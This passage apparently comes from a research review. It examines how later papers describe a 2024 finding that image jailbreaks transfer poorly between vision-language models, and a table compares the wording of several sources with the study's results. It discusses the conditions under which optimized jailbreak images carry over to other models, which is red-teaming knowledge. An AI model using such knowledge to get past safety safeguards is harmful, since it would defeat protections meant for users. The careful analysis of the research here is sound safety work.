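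The attack papers that cite the 2024 finding test new methods, mostly on other models and with other judges, so they are not replications, and the number of citations doesn't make the finding better established. Some of these papers do contain new evidence, such as the poor transfer of older attacks in the tests by Cui and colleagues, but that evidence has to be assessed separately.

Later descriptions also vary in how well they match what the study found.

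| Source | Wording | How it compares with the 2024 results |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues, abstract | Transferable images are "extremely difficult to obtain" | Accurate for the method they used |
| Rylan Schaeffer's website | Image jailbreaks "don't transfer well" | Accurate, but leaves out the method |
| Zhang and colleagues | Jailbreak images "often fail to transfer" | Too mild for dissimilar models, where failure was nearly universal |
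| Gupta and colleagues, abstract | Two studies were "unable to" transfer image jailbreaks | Describes an unsuccessful search, but omits the near-copies |
| Gupta and colleagues, main text | Image jailbreaks "do not transfer between VLMs" | Too strong; ignores the near-copies |
| Gupta and colleagues, figure caption | "Non-transferability" between the Prismatic VLMs | Wrong as stated; the near-copies were Prismatic models |

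Schaeffer is an author of both the 2024 study and the paper by Gupta and colleagues, so the stronger wording, that images don't transfer, is surely shorthand and not a disagreement about the facts. But it omits one of the better pieces of evidence for Gupta and colleagues' own argument, the partial transfer between near-copies. They propose that image jailbreaks transfer only between models that represent images alike, and this explanation predicts that partial transfer.

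Zhang and colleagues' description is confusing for a different reason. They credit earlier attacks with showing that "multimodal jailbreak vulnerabilities often generalize across architectures", then shortly afterwards write that jailbreak images often fail to transfer. Both statements could be true of different attacks, but together they don't tell a reader whether an image optimized on one model is likely to work on another. That depends on how the attacker made the image, how closely the models are related and how often the target would have complied anyway, and a one-line citation usually omits all three.
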